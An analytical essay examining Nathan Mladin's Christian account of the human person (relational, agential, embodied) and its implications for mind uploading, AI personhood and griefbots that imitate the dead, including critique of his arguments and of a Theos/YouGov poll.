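# Nathan Mladin's Christian account of the human person and what it says about artificial intelligence

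## Who Nathan Mladin is and what he says a human being is

Nathan Mladin is a Christian theologian who writes about technology, especially what its makers and users think a human being is. He has a doctorate from Queen's University Belfast in systematic theology, the study of how Christian doctrines fit together. In 2016 he joined Theos, a Christian think tank in London, where he is a senior researcher. Seen & Unseen, an online magazine that publishes his essays, lists him as a member of the Oxford Collaboration on Theology and AI at the University of Oxford.

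Mladin sets out most of his thinking about AI in three texts. *Data and Dignity* (2023) describes how companies and states collect and analyse personal data, and proposes a new account of privacy in response. *AI and the Afterlife* (2024) discusses chatbots that imitate the dead and the hope of copying a person's mind to a computer. *Am I a project or a person?*, a short essay published in Seen & Unseen in 2025, is about transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and death, with technology. *Data and Dignity* contains his fullest account of the human person, and the other two texts add theological grounds that it mostly lacks.

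### The image of God, and how little Mladin uses it

Theological anthropology is the part of theology concerned with what human beings are, where their worth comes from and what they are for. Much of it starts from a line in the first chapter of Genesis, where God makes human beings in his own image (in Latin, *imago Dei*). Jews and Christians share the idea. Lumbreras (2022) notes in *Does Artificial Intelligence Change Our Understanding of the Imago Dei?* that people have used it to defend the equal dignity of every person and to ground human rights. Genesis never explains what this image is. Dorobantu (2022), in *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, sorts the proposed answers into three groups.

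The traditional reading treats the image of God as a capacity, usually reason, and draws heavily on Aristotle's definition of humans as rational animals. Dorobantu says few theologians still hold it, because scientists have found most of the capacities once thought unique to humans, wholly or partly, in other animals. Another reading treats the image as a task. A king in the ancient Near East was the image of a god because he ruled on the god's behalf. On this reading, humans likewise bear God's image by representing God in the world and caring for it. The relational reading finds the image in the relationship to which God calls human beings and in their relationships with one another. Its defenders point out that the Christian God, the Trinity, is himself a relationship of three persons.

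Mladin never says which reading he prefers. The phrase "image of God" appears only once in the three texts, in the fourth chapter of *Data and Dignity*, where he gives three reasons why all human beings have a dignity they cannot lose: God created them, they bear God's image, and they stand in an essential relation to God whether or not they acknowledge it. The context suggests the relational reading, and a page later he appeals to the Trinity much as proponents of that reading do. He does not develop the ideas of ruling or stewardship.

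Mladin argues against the capacity reading, though his target is a philosopher and not a theologian. In an interview, John Tasioulas, then director of the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford, had identified dignity with the ability to engage in rational self-determination. Mladin answers that young children, people with severe mental disabilities and people in deep comas have little or none of this ability, yet they deserve the same dignity as everyone else, so dignity cannot rest on it. The argument works against any capacity that some humans lack, and it requires no theology. It does not show that a relation to God is the right replacement. A secular reader could accept every one of these cases and ground equal worth in something else. Mladin puts a full discussion of theories of dignity beyond his scope and does not argue against the alternatives.

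### Relational, agential, embodied

Mladin grounds human dignity in the relation to God. That dignity consists in being the kind of creature a human being is, and other people have to respect it. He describes this creature as relational, agential and embodied. He introduces these terms to rethink privacy, so his examples of violation are mostly about data.

Mladin says human beings are relational, meaning that their relationships with God, other people and the non-human world make them who they are. He derives this from the Trinity, arguing that a God whose own being is relationship creates creatures who are relational at the deepest level. He asserts this step in one sentence and does not defend it. He uses the example of a house to illustrate what follows. People value the privacy of a home because they can raise a family and have friends round there, not only because it keeps the world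 out. He thinks privacy in general matters in the same way, because intimacy depends on it. Companies and states therefore violate people as relational creatures when they expose them to impersonal surveillance without having earned their trust, or when they turn their relationships into a product. On this view, Meta trades in its users' friendships as well as their data.

Mladin describes human beings as "agential", meaning that they can act intentionally. He defines agency as the capacity to think, feel and act without coercion or unwanted interference, and distinguishes it from the stronger autonomy of choosing one's own moral values. He draws on the work of Shoshana Zuboff, the Harvard scholar of "surveillance capitalism", but thinks she is wrong to make that stronger autonomy the foundation of privacy. He grounds agency instead in a likeness to God's way of acting. God's actions agree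 with who God is, and human beings, though often hypocrites, are called to act in keeping with who they are and to give a truthful account of what they have done. Mladin argues that designers violate agency when they build products that encourage compulsive or thoughtless action, such as social media feeds that people scroll through obsessively and cookie notices that steer visitors towards the most surveillance.

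Agency fits poorly in this list because it is a capacity, and Mladin has just denied that dignity rests on capacities. He partly addresses this by writing of agency "or the potential for it", according to a person's stage or condition. In a note he adds that nobody should measure a severely disabled person's agency against an able-bodied person's, and that for some people bodily presence alone is enough to count as agency. His motive is easy to respect, but if lying unconscious in a hospital bed expresses agency, the word no longer refers specifically to intentional action. The account is more consistent if agency is something others must protect wherever it exists, and not a requirement for dignity. Mladin can take this view because he grounds dignity in the relation to God, so he may not need the broader definition.

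"Embodied" means that the body, with its strength, limits and vulnerabilities, is part of who a person is. In *Data and Dignity*, Mladin barely argues for this beyond saying that theological anthropology assumes it, but he is clear about what violates it, including designs that exploit human weaknesses for profit and, much more broadly, the trend towards ever more augmentation of the body and full immersion in virtual worlds.

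Mladin gives the missing grounds a year later, in *AI and the Afterlife*. He begins with Genesis, which he reads as theological poetry rather than primitive science. God moulds the human body from dust as a potter moulds clay, and Mladin emphasises that God stoops to do this for humans alone. The claim that God does this only for humans is doubtful, since a few verses later God also forms the animals out of the ground (Genesis 2:19). But Mladin's case depends only on the body being God's own careful work, an idea he also finds in Psalm 139, where the poet praises God for knitting him together in his mother's womb.

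The Incarnation, the Christian belief that God became a human being with a human body in Jesus Christ, carries more weight than either text. If God took on a body, then a body cannot be an embarrassment or a mere container for the mind. Mladin adds that Jesus, in Christian belief, ascended to heaven still bearing the scars of his execution, and he takes this to affirm disabled bodies as much as able ones. For a reader who accepts the doctrine, this is a powerful argument, and unlike the creation texts, it gives the body a place in God's own life as well as in what God made.

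By 2025 Mladin rests the whole account on Christ. In the Seen & Unseen essay he calls Jesus the "archetypal human" and the "second Adam", a title he takes from St Paul. He sees Jesus as more than an admirable person with good moral teaching. He holds that all human beings, past, present and future, are somehow caught up in Christ, who redeems and fulfils them, and that Christ's life, death and resurrection reveal what it is to be truly human. Christ thus gives the account a measure of what a human being is for, and a person who is relational, agential and embodied, as every human being is, could still fall far short of it. Mladin also concludes that human limits are gifts. He does not mention the image of God here either, which is slightly surprising, because Paul calls Christ the image of God (2 Corinthians 4:4) and the verse would have tied the 2025 essay to the 2023 one.

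### From an account of the person to a test for technology

This account applies to machines only with a further premise, which Mladin states in the introduction to *Data and Dignity*. He writes that technology is "morally freighted rather than neutral", meaning that it always carries an implicit vision of the human being and of the good, and that it shapes its users, often without their noticing. This premise rests on his more general view that every ethics depends on a view of what a human being is, which in turn depends on a wider worldview, so everyone who judges a technology does so from within some worldview.

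Mladin's evidence supports his claim that technology shapes people better than his claim that it always carries a vision of the human. To illustrate that technology is never neutral, he points to police software that forecasts crime from past records and so sends officers back to districts they already over-police. This is good evidence that a tool can have moral effects its users never chose. Saying that the tool contains a view of what a human being is goes further, and "always" is a strong word when technology includes objects as simple as kettles. In practice Mladin is more careful than his slogan suggests. For example, he distinguishes criticising Facebook from opposing all social media, and he puts much of the blame on a business model built on advertising. It seems fairer to attribute a vision of the human to a design together with the incentives behind it.

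In his fourth chapter, Mladin applies his test by following a procedure, though he does not spell it out. The clearest example is his criticism of the usual idea of privacy as the user's control over personal data. Here he is testing an ideal that regulators and engineers build into systems, rather than a device.

1. Find the picture of the human being that the technology or ideal assumes. Privacy as control assumes a self-determining individual who releases information by deliberate choice.
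2. Compare that picture with the three-part account. Real people give away data they would not recognise as data, such as how long they hover over an item or how many tabs they have open. They are also open to influence: Mladin cites the legal scholar Ari Ezra Waldman, who argues that good feelings about a website go with a greater willingness to disclose.
3. Ask what the gap does to people. Here the ideal gives users a job they cannot do and then leaves them responsible for the results. It was meant to protect their agency and it overwhelms it.

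The assumed picture in that example is too grand, but such a picture can also be too low. In *Defending Privacy*, a summary of the longer essay, Mladin (2023) argues that the data industry treats people as "digital livestock", farmed for their money and milked for their attention. No company professes this view of its customers. Mladin infers it from what the industry does, which is a weakness in the procedure because two critics could infer different pictures from the same product. A defender of Google Maps might say it treats its users as travellers who want to get home quickly. Mladin concedes that people cherish such conveniences, and he gives no rule for deciding between rival interpretations. The third step helps somewhat, because researchers can check what a product does to its users even where they disagree about the philosophy behind it.

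### Whether the test needs Christian belief

The second step measures technologies against an account that Mladin draws from Christian doctrine, which raises the question of who else can use it. In *Data and Dignity*, he expects overlap with other religious and non-religious views of the person and invites readers to find it for themselves. In *AI and the Afterlife*, he says that cherishing the body is not uniquely Christian and cites in support embodied cognition, a research programme holding that thinking depends on the body beyond the brain and on its surroundings. But in the Seen & Unseen essay, he writes that neuroscience, secular anthropologies and economics cannot resolve the present crisis, which can be resolved "only through engaging with Christian anthropology".

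Most of the conflict disappears if the two claims are about different things. A psychologist can agree that relationships form people without believing in the Trinity, and the comparison in the second step requires only that much. Christian doctrine adds a reason why someone with few or no abilities counts as much as anyone else, and a purpose for human life, which for Mladin is communion with God. He was never neutral about either, and even in 2023 he called his basis for privacy "truer" than the individualist one. "Engaging with" Christian anthropology also doesn't require believing it, and in the 2025 essay Mladin cites Aristotle, who was not a Christian, on what flourishing means.

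The essay's last sentence is harder to reconcile with Mladin's expectation that people of other convictions would share the work of judging technologies. He writes that people can wisely discern how to use the gifts of technology only from this centre, meaning humanity's fulfilment in Christ. Yet an atheist who opposes manipulative design because it preys on weakness, corrodes trust and bypasses intention has reached Mladin's 2023 verdict for the same reasons he gave, and it is hard to see what is unwise about that reasoning. One could soften the sentence so that it refers to complete wisdom, or to wisdom about ultimate ends, but Mladin does not do so or comment on the change of tone.

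How far a non-Christian can agree with Mladin therefore depends on the premise. A Jewish reader shares Genesis, Psalm 139 and the image of God, but not the Incarnation. A secular reader can accept the three adjectives and the argument from infants and coma patients, but has to find another ground for equal worth. Of the doctrines Mladin draws on, the image of God has perhaps the best record of persuading people outside the churches, given its part in the case for human rights, but he uses it least. His central premise by 2025, that Christ is the measure of humanity, is among the hardest for a non-Christian to accept.

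## Can a machine have a mind or be a person?

Mladin comes closest to this question in the second part of *AI and the Afterlife*, where he argues against mind uploading, the hypothetical copying or transfer of a person's mind to a computer. An upload is supposed to be a particular person who already exists, whereas an ordinary AI model isn't a copy of anyone. Mladin discusses uploads at length but says very little about other machine minds, so readers have to infer much of what he would think about them.

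Mladin accepts that mind uploading does not exist, but he takes it seriously because he sees it as a crude, fictional version of the merger between human beings and computers that influential technologists do want. In *Is Digital Resurrection Possible?*, Mladin (2024) distinguishes uploads from today's chatbots that imitate the dead. The chatbots use a person's letters, videos and voice notes, while an upload would use data from inside the brain.

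### The argument against uploading

Mladin does not set his argument out in steps, but it runs roughly as follows.

1. The mind is not reducible to the brain.
2. A person's identity does not lie in the mind alone. It also depends on emotions, the body, relationships and surroundings.
3. The body is part of the person and not a container for the mind.
4. An upload would copy, at most, the workings of the brain.
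5. So an upload would not be the person it copied.

Mladin uses the term "physicalist fallacy" for the belief that the mind can be reduced to the brain. Physicalism is the broader view that everything about a person, including the mind, is physical. He thinks the idea of uploading a mind depends on the narrower belief, because if a mind is only a mechanical process, engineers could run the same process outside the body. He objects that no description of neurons, however complex, captures what it is like to see a colour or feel pain.

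Mladin then cites Noreen Herzfeld, a professor of science and religion at St John's University, on brain science. Herzfeld points out that chemicals such as serotonin, dopamine and oxytocin change the thresholds at which neurons fire, so a neuron is more complicated than an on-off switch. Neurons also fire without any stimulus or deliberate thought. This spontaneous firing accounts for almost 95 per cent of brain activity, and nobody yet knows why it happens or how it affects thought. The gut has its own nervous system, and Herzfeld concludes that a complete model of a human mind would have to simulate the brain, the gut and the millions of bacteria that live there. The brain alone has over 80 billion neurons, each able to connect to several thousand others, and Mladin thinks the task "seems insurmountable".

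These are two separate objections. If no physical description captures pain, one that includes the gut will not capture it either. Serotonin and gut bacteria are as physical as neurons, so a physicalist can accept everything Herzfeld says and conclude that the mind depends on more of the body than people used to think.

The mystery of consciousness is the better objection to physicalism, but it is not clearly an objection to machine minds. The philosopher David Chalmers is best known for arguing that consciousness cannot be reduced to physical processes, yet according to Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, he also thinks that people may be able to build conscious machines fairly soon. Conversely, someone could hold that the mind is entirely physical but that only living brain tissue can produce one. Uploading requires functionalism, the view that a mind depends on the organisation of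 its parts and not on their material. Functionalism looks a little like both reducing the mind to the brain and believing in a soul-like essence that could leave the body for the cloud, which may explain why Mladin accuses transhumanists of both.

On identity, Mladin argues against Francis Crick's claim that a person is "nothing but a pack of neurons". He cites interpersonal neurobiology, championed by the psychiatrist Daniel Siegel, which studies how relationships shape the mind and brain. Its evidence includes studies of how people's brain activity synchronises while they interact, and of how an infant's identity forms through the way its carers respond to it. Mladin concludes that minds "fundamentally permeate one another". This goes further than the studies, which show that other people help to cause us to be who we are, because a cause need not be part of its effect. If a mother's care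 changed her son's nervous system, a sufficiently detailed copy of that system would include the change.

The argument from relationships is better than the one from neuroscience. A copy of a man might remember his mother perfectly and still not be her son, because she never gave birth to it or brought it up. Mladin touches on this when he asks whether an upload should have legal rights and own the memories it was made from, but he leaves both questions open.

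Mladin supports his view of the body with science as well as theology. He draws on the ethicist Victoria Lorrimar, who wrote about mind uploading in light of embodied cognition. She quotes a definition of embodied cognition in which parts of the body outside the brain play a "causal or physically constitutive role" in thinking. Mladin does not say which role he means, though the difference matters for uploading. If the body only causes certain thoughts, a simulated body that sent the same signals might do as well, but if the body is part of the thinking itself, replacing it changes the thinking.

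Some of Mladin's opponents think about the body as well as the brain. He reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines uploaded minds with simulated bodies that give the same sensations as real ones, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil also thinks an uploaded mind would need a body. Mladin doubts that simulated touch would satisfy anyone. He quotes the physicist Michio Kaku, who warns that a brain without a body might go mad like a prisoner in solitary confinement, and Herzfeld, who compares uploads to ghosts. These are good reasons to dread becoming an upload, but they assume that the upload would be someone who could suffer. Herzfeld also suggests that uploads would lose the ability to feel and so be more like zombies, but in that case they could not suffer from a lack of touch.

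### The person as a pattern

The rival view is that a person is a pattern. Hans Moravec, a robotics pioneer at Carnegie Mellon University, defined himself as the pattern and process going on in his head and body. If the process survives, he survives, and "the rest is mere jelly". Kurzweil reaches a similar view from biology. The body replaces most of its cells within weeks, and even long-lived neurons replace all their molecules within a month, so he compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream.

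Mladin quotes Moravec's "jelly" as an example of contempt for the body, which is fair. But Moravec defines a person as a pattern of what goes on in the body as well as the head, so pointing out that the gut matters does not refute him, because the pattern can include the gut.

Kurzweil himself raises a harder problem when he asks whether, if someone copied his pattern, he would be the original, the copy or both. Mladin quotes the question but unfortunately does not pursue it. Suppose a scan leaves a woman unharmed, and an upload with all her memories starts up in a machine. She and the upload cannot be the same person, since either could die while the other carried on. Having the right pattern is therefore not enough to be a particular person, and this argument depends on neither theology nor any estimate of the brain's complexity. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that identity is not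 what matters in survival, and that a copy who continues someone's memories and plans may be about as good as ordinary survival. A transhumanist can accept this view, but must then stop telling people that they will wake up inside the machine.

Mladin cannot simply reject the pattern view, because he cites a Christian version of it with approval. John Polkinghorne, a Cambridge physicist and theologian, described the soul as an "almost infinitely complex, dynamic, information-bearing pattern" in which the body's matter is organised at any one time. Mladin says this is consistent with mainstream Christian teaching and, "perhaps surprisingly", with Kurzweil. This account raises the question of why a computer could not store a soul.

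The best reply is that Polkinghorne meant the pattern of a living body. He believed that God remembers the pattern after death and gives it a new body at the resurrection. On this view, a stored pattern is only a record of a person. The reply works well against the claim that a file on a disk is a person, but less well against the same claim about a running simulation, which in a sense carries out the pattern. It also brings back the problem of copies, because one can ask why the person God raises is the same person and not a replica. Mladin does not address this, but he could answer that God's continuing relation with each person preserves their identity through death. That would fit his view that dignity rests on the same relation.

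### Uploading and resurrection

Mladin extends the argument from complexity to a person's relationships. If relationships with other people and all other living things are part of a person, he reasons, then uploading one person would mean uploading the entire cosmos, and no conceivable computer could hold that much information. In his view, only God could do it. Mladin suggests thinking of God as a super-computer that stores and runs the whole world, though he calls the analogy limited. He readily admits that he is restating traditional Christian teaching about the last things in technological language.

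This argument claims too much to work against engineers. People lose friends, limbs and home towns without becoming somebody else, so not every relationship can be essential to who they are, and Mladin gives no way of telling which ones are. His other points about complexity, such as the brain's 80 billion neurons, show that copying a brain would be hard but not that it is impossible. He could make a better reply. If Herzfeld is right about the gut and Lorrimar is right about thinking, a more faithful copy would be more like an organism, with an organism's needs and weaknesses, so a successful upload would not be much of an escape from the body.

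Mladin distinguishes uploading from the Christian hope of resurrection because uploading is an attempt to escape the body. He says that transhumanists and Christians both think human beings need release from their present mortal condition, but transhumanists look to technology to do away with the vulnerable body, while Christians look to God to redeem it. Christians therefore see the future body as a gift, previewed in the risen Jesus, rather than as the human project transhumanists take it to be. Mladin also says that transhumanists treat death as purely physical and eternal life as endless duration, whereas Christians see death primarily as alienation from God and eternal life as a better kind of life, not just a longer one.

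The contrast between duration and quality is exaggerated. Transhumanists want wider experience and sharper minds as well as more years, and Mladin's own Seen & Unseen essay describes them as hoping to expand their capacities and choices without limit. The contrast between project and gift holds up better. Even a perfect upload would do nothing about alienation from God, so a Christian has a reason not to put much hope in it. This gives a secular reader no reason to think that uploading would fail. Mladin still sees the transhumanists' hope as a sign of what Ecclesiastes calls "eternity in the human heart", and says nobody should dismiss it out of hand.

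### AI models that copy nobody

The arguments about identity do not apply to an ordinary AI model, because it is not meant to be the continuation of a particular human being. The argument from embodied cognition might apply, but its evidence comes from creatures with bodies. That human thought depends on a body does not show that all thought does.

Mladin's sources do contain a reply. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, whom he cites, argue that people everywhere share many basic metaphors because they have the same kinds of bodies. Mladin's example is "a warm welcome", which makes sense because a welcome can actually feel warm. He also quotes the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist, who says that words explained by other words "eventually have to come back to the body". A language model can use "a warm welcome" correctly without ever having felt warm, but on McGilchrist's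 view it lacks what gives the phrase its meaning. This is plausible for warmth but less so for language in general. People blind from birth learn to talk sensibly about colour from what others say, though they have bodies and other senses to build on.

Mladin says little about whether machines can understand, and his remarks are not quite consistent. He asks whether a digital replica could be a person without a body, adds "If so, on what basis?", and does not answer. He says that people who talk to simulations of their dead may wrongly believe that their loved ones hear and understand them. But they may only be mistaken about who is listening, since a chatbot that understood every word would still not be the dead person. Yet he also writes that Replika, a companion app, "can understand the meaning of messages". He probably means, as software companies do, that it processes a message well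 enough to answer it. It is still an odd lapse, because a few pages later he criticises a journalist for writing as if chatbots could have the personalities and memories of the dead.

He also warns that people are predisposed to see persons everywhere, in dolls, clouds, pets and robots. The warning is sound, but pets do have minds, so people who see them as persons are at least partly right. We can't tell from the predisposition itself whether robots are more like pets or dolls.

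Mladin's 2025 essay does not address this question. It opens with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who saw nothing wrong with human beings gradually turning into cyborgs. Mladin objects to that view. Noema reports that Hinton also believes conscious machines already exist, but Mladin does not mention this belief.

The Oxford Collaboration on Theology and AI (OCTAI), a group Mladin belongs to, has been more direct. Those who sign the letter in OCTAI's *Oxford Oath and open letter text* agree that intelligence does not give artificial systems "equality of moral worth with humans". OCTAI lists Mladin among the participants in the workshop it convened to produce the first version of the oath, but that does not show that the wording is his. The statement leaves open whether an AI could have a lesser moral status on other grounds, such as an ability to suffer, so that people could wrong it.

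Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI goes further and denies that AI has an inner life. *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI* collects several responses. Cameron Berg argues that the encyclical is inconsistent because it condemns the Church's overconfidence in its long defence of slavery but is just as overconfident about machines. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the Pope is wrong to deny that AI can think. Berg's criticism applies less to Mladin, who claims less, although his view that simulations cannot love because they lack a body and soul comes close to denying that AI has an inner life.

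### What Mladin's premises imply

The rest is inference. Mladin bases human dignity on a relation to God, not on any ability, so no feat of intelligence could earn a machine the same dignity. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that month of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certifies it as correct. The result is awkward for anyone who thinks human beings matter because they can reason. They must accept either that the machine now has a share in that worth or that reasoning was never the whole basis for it.

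The proof counts against any claim that all reasoning needs a body, but Mladin's view of human worth does not depend on that claim. The proof also fits the history he tells, in which Descartes wanted a kind of thinking free of the body and mathematics became the perfect candidate. It would not be surprising if machines excelled first at the thinking that seems to need a body least.

The same principle makes it harder for him to exclude machines. If infants and coma patients have full dignity whatever their abilities, he cannot deny it to a machine merely because the machine does not understand or feel. Ward, in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, instead sets out necessary conditions for AI personhood that focus on agency, self-awareness and theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. Ward finds the evidence on current systems inconclusive, but researchers can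 look for more. Mladin would have to exclude machines by saying that God relates to human beings differently, which no experiment could test. He also says that God is present to the entire cosmos, so he needs to explain what is special about God's relationship with humans. Theologians usually explain this by saying that humans are made in the image of God, but Mladin barely uses that idea.

Dorobantu argues that theologians can refine their accounts of human nature by looking at the intelligences that computer scientists try to build, because the technology makes some hypotheses more plausible than others. By that method, human-level AI would challenge more than the view that human beings bear God's image through their capacities. If they bear it by caring for the world on God's behalf, an AI that looked after forests and hospitals better than they do would seem to have a claim to it. If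 they bear it through relationships, much depends on whether a machine can have relationships.

Clocksin takes that last possibility seriously in *Religion and the Android*, imagining humanlike robots that people accept as equals and that make their own claim to a nonhuman kind of personhood through many relationships over long periods. Such androids might even need a form of religious reasoning. In *I and Thou*, the Jewish philosopher Martin Buber had already allowed that a person can address a tree or a cat as a "Thou" and not merely use it as an "It". By that standard, people could owe a conscious machine a personal response even if it neither resembled nor replaced a human being. But Buber's example of the tree also shows that someone can take this attitude towards a thing without establishing that it has a mind.

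Mladin's account is open to this kind of challenge because he says that relationships make people who they are. His best defence is that the relation to God comes first, so human friendship alone could not make a machine a person in his sense. But nothing in his premises rules out God calling a machine into such a relation, and he does not say how anyone would know if this had happened.

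## Can a simulation take part in a relationship?

If relationships make people who they are, as Mladin believes, it matters who or what those relationships are with. He discusses this in the first part of *AI and the Afterlife*, on griefbots, which are chatbots and avatars that imitate a particular dead person. Unlike uploaded minds, griefbots already exist, and the simplest cost only a few dollars to use.

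### How a griefbot works

A griefbot is built from material a dead person left behind, such as emails, text messages, social media posts and voice recordings. Spitale and Germani (2025), in *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, describe systems, often built on large language models, that learn from this material to answer in the first person as the dead person might have. The bot composes new sentences in that person's style, so it inevitably says things the person never said. Some services need only a description and a few writing samples. Kidd and Nieto McAvoy (2025), in *Synthetic afterlives*, used their own data to test four services. After they described the person being imitated as funny, kind, energetic and driven, the bot from one service, You, Only Virtual, kept repeating the description to them.

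HereAfter AI, one of Mladin's main examples, relies instead on recordings that people make while they are still alive. James Vlahos developed it after learning that his father had terminal cancer. A virtual interviewer asks about subjects such as childhood and work, records the answers and files them with photographs. A granddaughter can later ask about her grandfather's first job and hear him describe it. The software chooses which recording to play but does not make up answers. Vlahos has considered using generative AI to make the conversations more flexible, while still limiting them to what the person recorded. He worries that relatives would have a "horrible and deceptive experience" if the AI invented things, and Mladin praises his sense of responsibility.

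Mladin contrasts this caution with a 2020 South Korean documentary in which Jang Ji-sung put on a virtual reality headset and met an avatar of her daughter Na-yeon, who had died aged seven. Technologists had built the avatar from photographs and memories with the help of a child actor. It asked Jang where she had been and whether she had been thinking of Na-yeon. The documentary maker said he aimed to remember Na-yeon, not recreate her. But the avatar's questions could make it seem that Na-yeon had been waiting for her mother, which a photograph could not do.

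### Keepsakes and confusion

Defenders of griefbots say the bots are only the latest way of remembering the dead. People have long kept locks of hair, and some now wear jewellery containing ashes or have teddy bears made from a dead relative's clothes. Mladin replies that AI simulations, unlike these keepsakes, blur the distinction between the person who died and the means of remembering her.

This history is too simple, because spiritualist mediums claimed to let the dead speak long before chatbots existed. *Can you really talk to the dead using AI?* (Nieto McAvoy, 2025) traces griefbots to that tradition. Mladin could accept the comparison, since Christians have usually condemned séances too.

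It is less clear that people who use griefbots are confused. *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* (Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) draws on the view that users are playing make-believe. Joshua Barbeau, who made a chatbot of his dead fiancée, Jessica, said he knew intellectually that it wasn't her, but that "your emotions are not an intellectual thing". Hatherley and colleagues admit that grief can strain the pretence. Rebecca Nolan built a bot of her father. When she learned that her mother was dying, she half hoped that if the bot worked, she would not have to lose her mother as well.

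Mladin allows for such cases in his report, where he writes that people may believe "subliminally" that the dead hear and understand them. He is less careful in an interview with Premier Christian News, where he says users are deceived because "you think you're interacting with the actual presence of your loved one", which Barbeau plainly did not think.

The evidence is better for a different kind of confusion. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had used a griefbot for at least a month. One woman showed an old photograph to the bot that imitated her grandmother. It replied that the day had been windy and that the woman had refused her scarf and wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. She had no memory of this and could not tell whether she had forgotten it or the bot had invented it. She knew she was talking to a machine, but its reply still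 made her doubt her own past. A lock of hair can't cause that doubt, and HereAfter's limits are meant to prevent it.

### Love and showing up

Mladin has another objection, which would hold even if nobody were deceived. He says that loving someone means showing up for them physically, through acts of care, generosity and even sacrifice. He calls simulations a promise of love that they cannot keep. He argues that they are "constitutionally incapable of love" because they have neither body nor soul, so they cannot show up for a person who shows up for them.

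Physical presence cannot be the whole of love. A mother who works abroad and sends her wages home loves the children she cannot hug, and Christians believe that God loved the world before he took a human body in the Incarnation. Having a body is not enough either. Mladin quotes a scene from the television series *Black Mirror* in which a grieving woman tells a robot copy of her boyfriend that it is "just a few ripples" of him. The robot has a body and could help her with physical tasks, but she complains that it has no history.

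Sacrifice is the more convincing part of his definition. The mother abroad gives up her comfort and years with her children for their sake. A griefbot loses no sleep by answering at three in the morning, and it has nothing else to give up if it has no mind or interests of its own. The argument therefore depends on whether a machine can have these, and Mladin assumes that it cannot when he says that simulations have no soul.

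Mladin nevertheless expects many people to settle for simulations. He thinks the tendency to see persons everywhere grows stronger when people are grieving and want someone back. He writes that if he could consult a convincing digital version of his father at a critical time, he might not care that it was not his real father. In *Love, Grief, and Hope*, a Theos report on attitudes to death, Pennington and Mladin (2023) describe ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot that asked open-ended questions like a therapist. Its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, was surprised when people asked to be left alone with it and told it their secrets. Those people were not necessarily grieving, but one man Li and Lan interviewed was. When the bot of his uncle forgot things, he attributed it to his uncle's age.

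### Mladin's verdict

Mladin thinks memorial tools may be legitimate if they use data collected ethically and with informed consent, and if their designers guard against manipulation and deception. He also allows that limited use of a griefbot might help some people accept a loss. But he says realistic, interactive simulations without such safeguards are "intrinsically manipulative" and prolong grief.

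If consent and honest design make a simulation acceptable, the manipulation comes from how a company builds and sells it. In the Premier interview, Mladin instead draws the line at simulations that talk back, which he says feel "intrinsically deceptive" and are a trap that Christians should avoid. "Intrinsically" is an odd word for a fault that safeguards can remove. The argument from love cannot explain either line, because neither HereAfter's recordings nor the avatar of Na-yeon could love anyone. His distinction between good and bad tools has to rest on deception and manipulation.

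Some secular ethicists agree with him on that basis. Spitale and Germani would accept a "digital ghost" only if the person had agreed to it while alive, the mourner had also agreed, and the system made clear that it was artificial. They also want it to preserve what the person said and not invent new memories, which is close to what Vlahos wants. Their conditions are more precise than Mladin's and do not depend on his theology.

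### What the Theos poll shows

To support his prediction that people may settle for simulations, Mladin cites a poll that Theos commissioned from YouGov. According to Field's *Religious correlates of emotional responses to death and dying*, YouGov questioned 2,569 UK adults online from 19 to 21 July 2023. YouGov asked them whether they agreed that interacting with a digital version of a dead loved one would comfort them.

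| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Disagreed | 62% |
| Agreed | 14% |
| Did not know | 13% |
| Neither agreed nor disagreed | 11% |

Mladin adds the last three figures and says that 38% of people are open to interacting with avatars of the dead or could be persuaded to. This overstates their openness, because only 14% said yes. People who don't know whether an avatar would comfort them haven't said they would try one, and some of the 62% might also be persuadable. The question was also about comfort, not use. Someone might try a griefbot out of curiosity without expecting comfort, or expect comfort and still think using one is wrong.

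The earlier report is more cautious. On a similar question, about creating a digital version of oneself, Pennington and Mladin count only people who agreed or were unsure as a potential market. The same method would give 27% here. When the poll asked people to choose up to three sources of emotional support after a death, only 1% chose an AI-powered grief counsellor.

Younger people were more positive. Among those aged 18 to 24, 21% agreed that a digital version of a loved one would comfort them, compared with 10% of those aged 55 and over. (The 21% figure is from Theos; Premier gives 24%.) Pennington and Mladin rightly say that one poll cannot show whether the young will keep this view as they age.

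### Whether griefbots do harm

Mladin's evidence that simulations harm mourners is weak. He quotes Kirsten Smith, a clinical research fellow at Oxford, who says that several studies link "proximity seeking", or trying to restore closeness to the dead person, with poorer mental health. Proximity seeking includes much more than using griefbots, and people whose grief is worst may be the most likely to seek closeness, so the link does not show that seeking it worsens their mental health.

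Much of the later work on the dangers is conceptual. In *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, Spitale and Germani warn that users could become stuck in mourning and that a child with an AI parent might not grasp that the real parent has died. These worries are sensible, but Spitale and Germani did not study users, and they say that empirical research is scarce. Cambridge researchers' warnings about "digital hauntings" were widely covered, but they rest on three scenarios the researchers invented, as Popular Science's *AI ethicists warn of ‘digital hauntings’ from dead loved ones* makes clear.

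In the test that King's College London publicised, Kidd and Nieto McAvoy tried the services themselves and did not recruit participants, because they did not want to harm people who might be grieving. They spent about two days on each service, so they could not show how months of use would affect a mourner. They found that the bots were often unconvincing. One used cheerful emojis when the conversation turned to death, and Nieto McAvoy writes that the more the researchers personalised the bots, the more artificial they felt. This counts against Mladin's fear of hyper-realistic simulations, but only for the products of the time. The published screenshots date from autumn 2024, when one of the services ran on GPT-4, and newer models are probably much more convincing.

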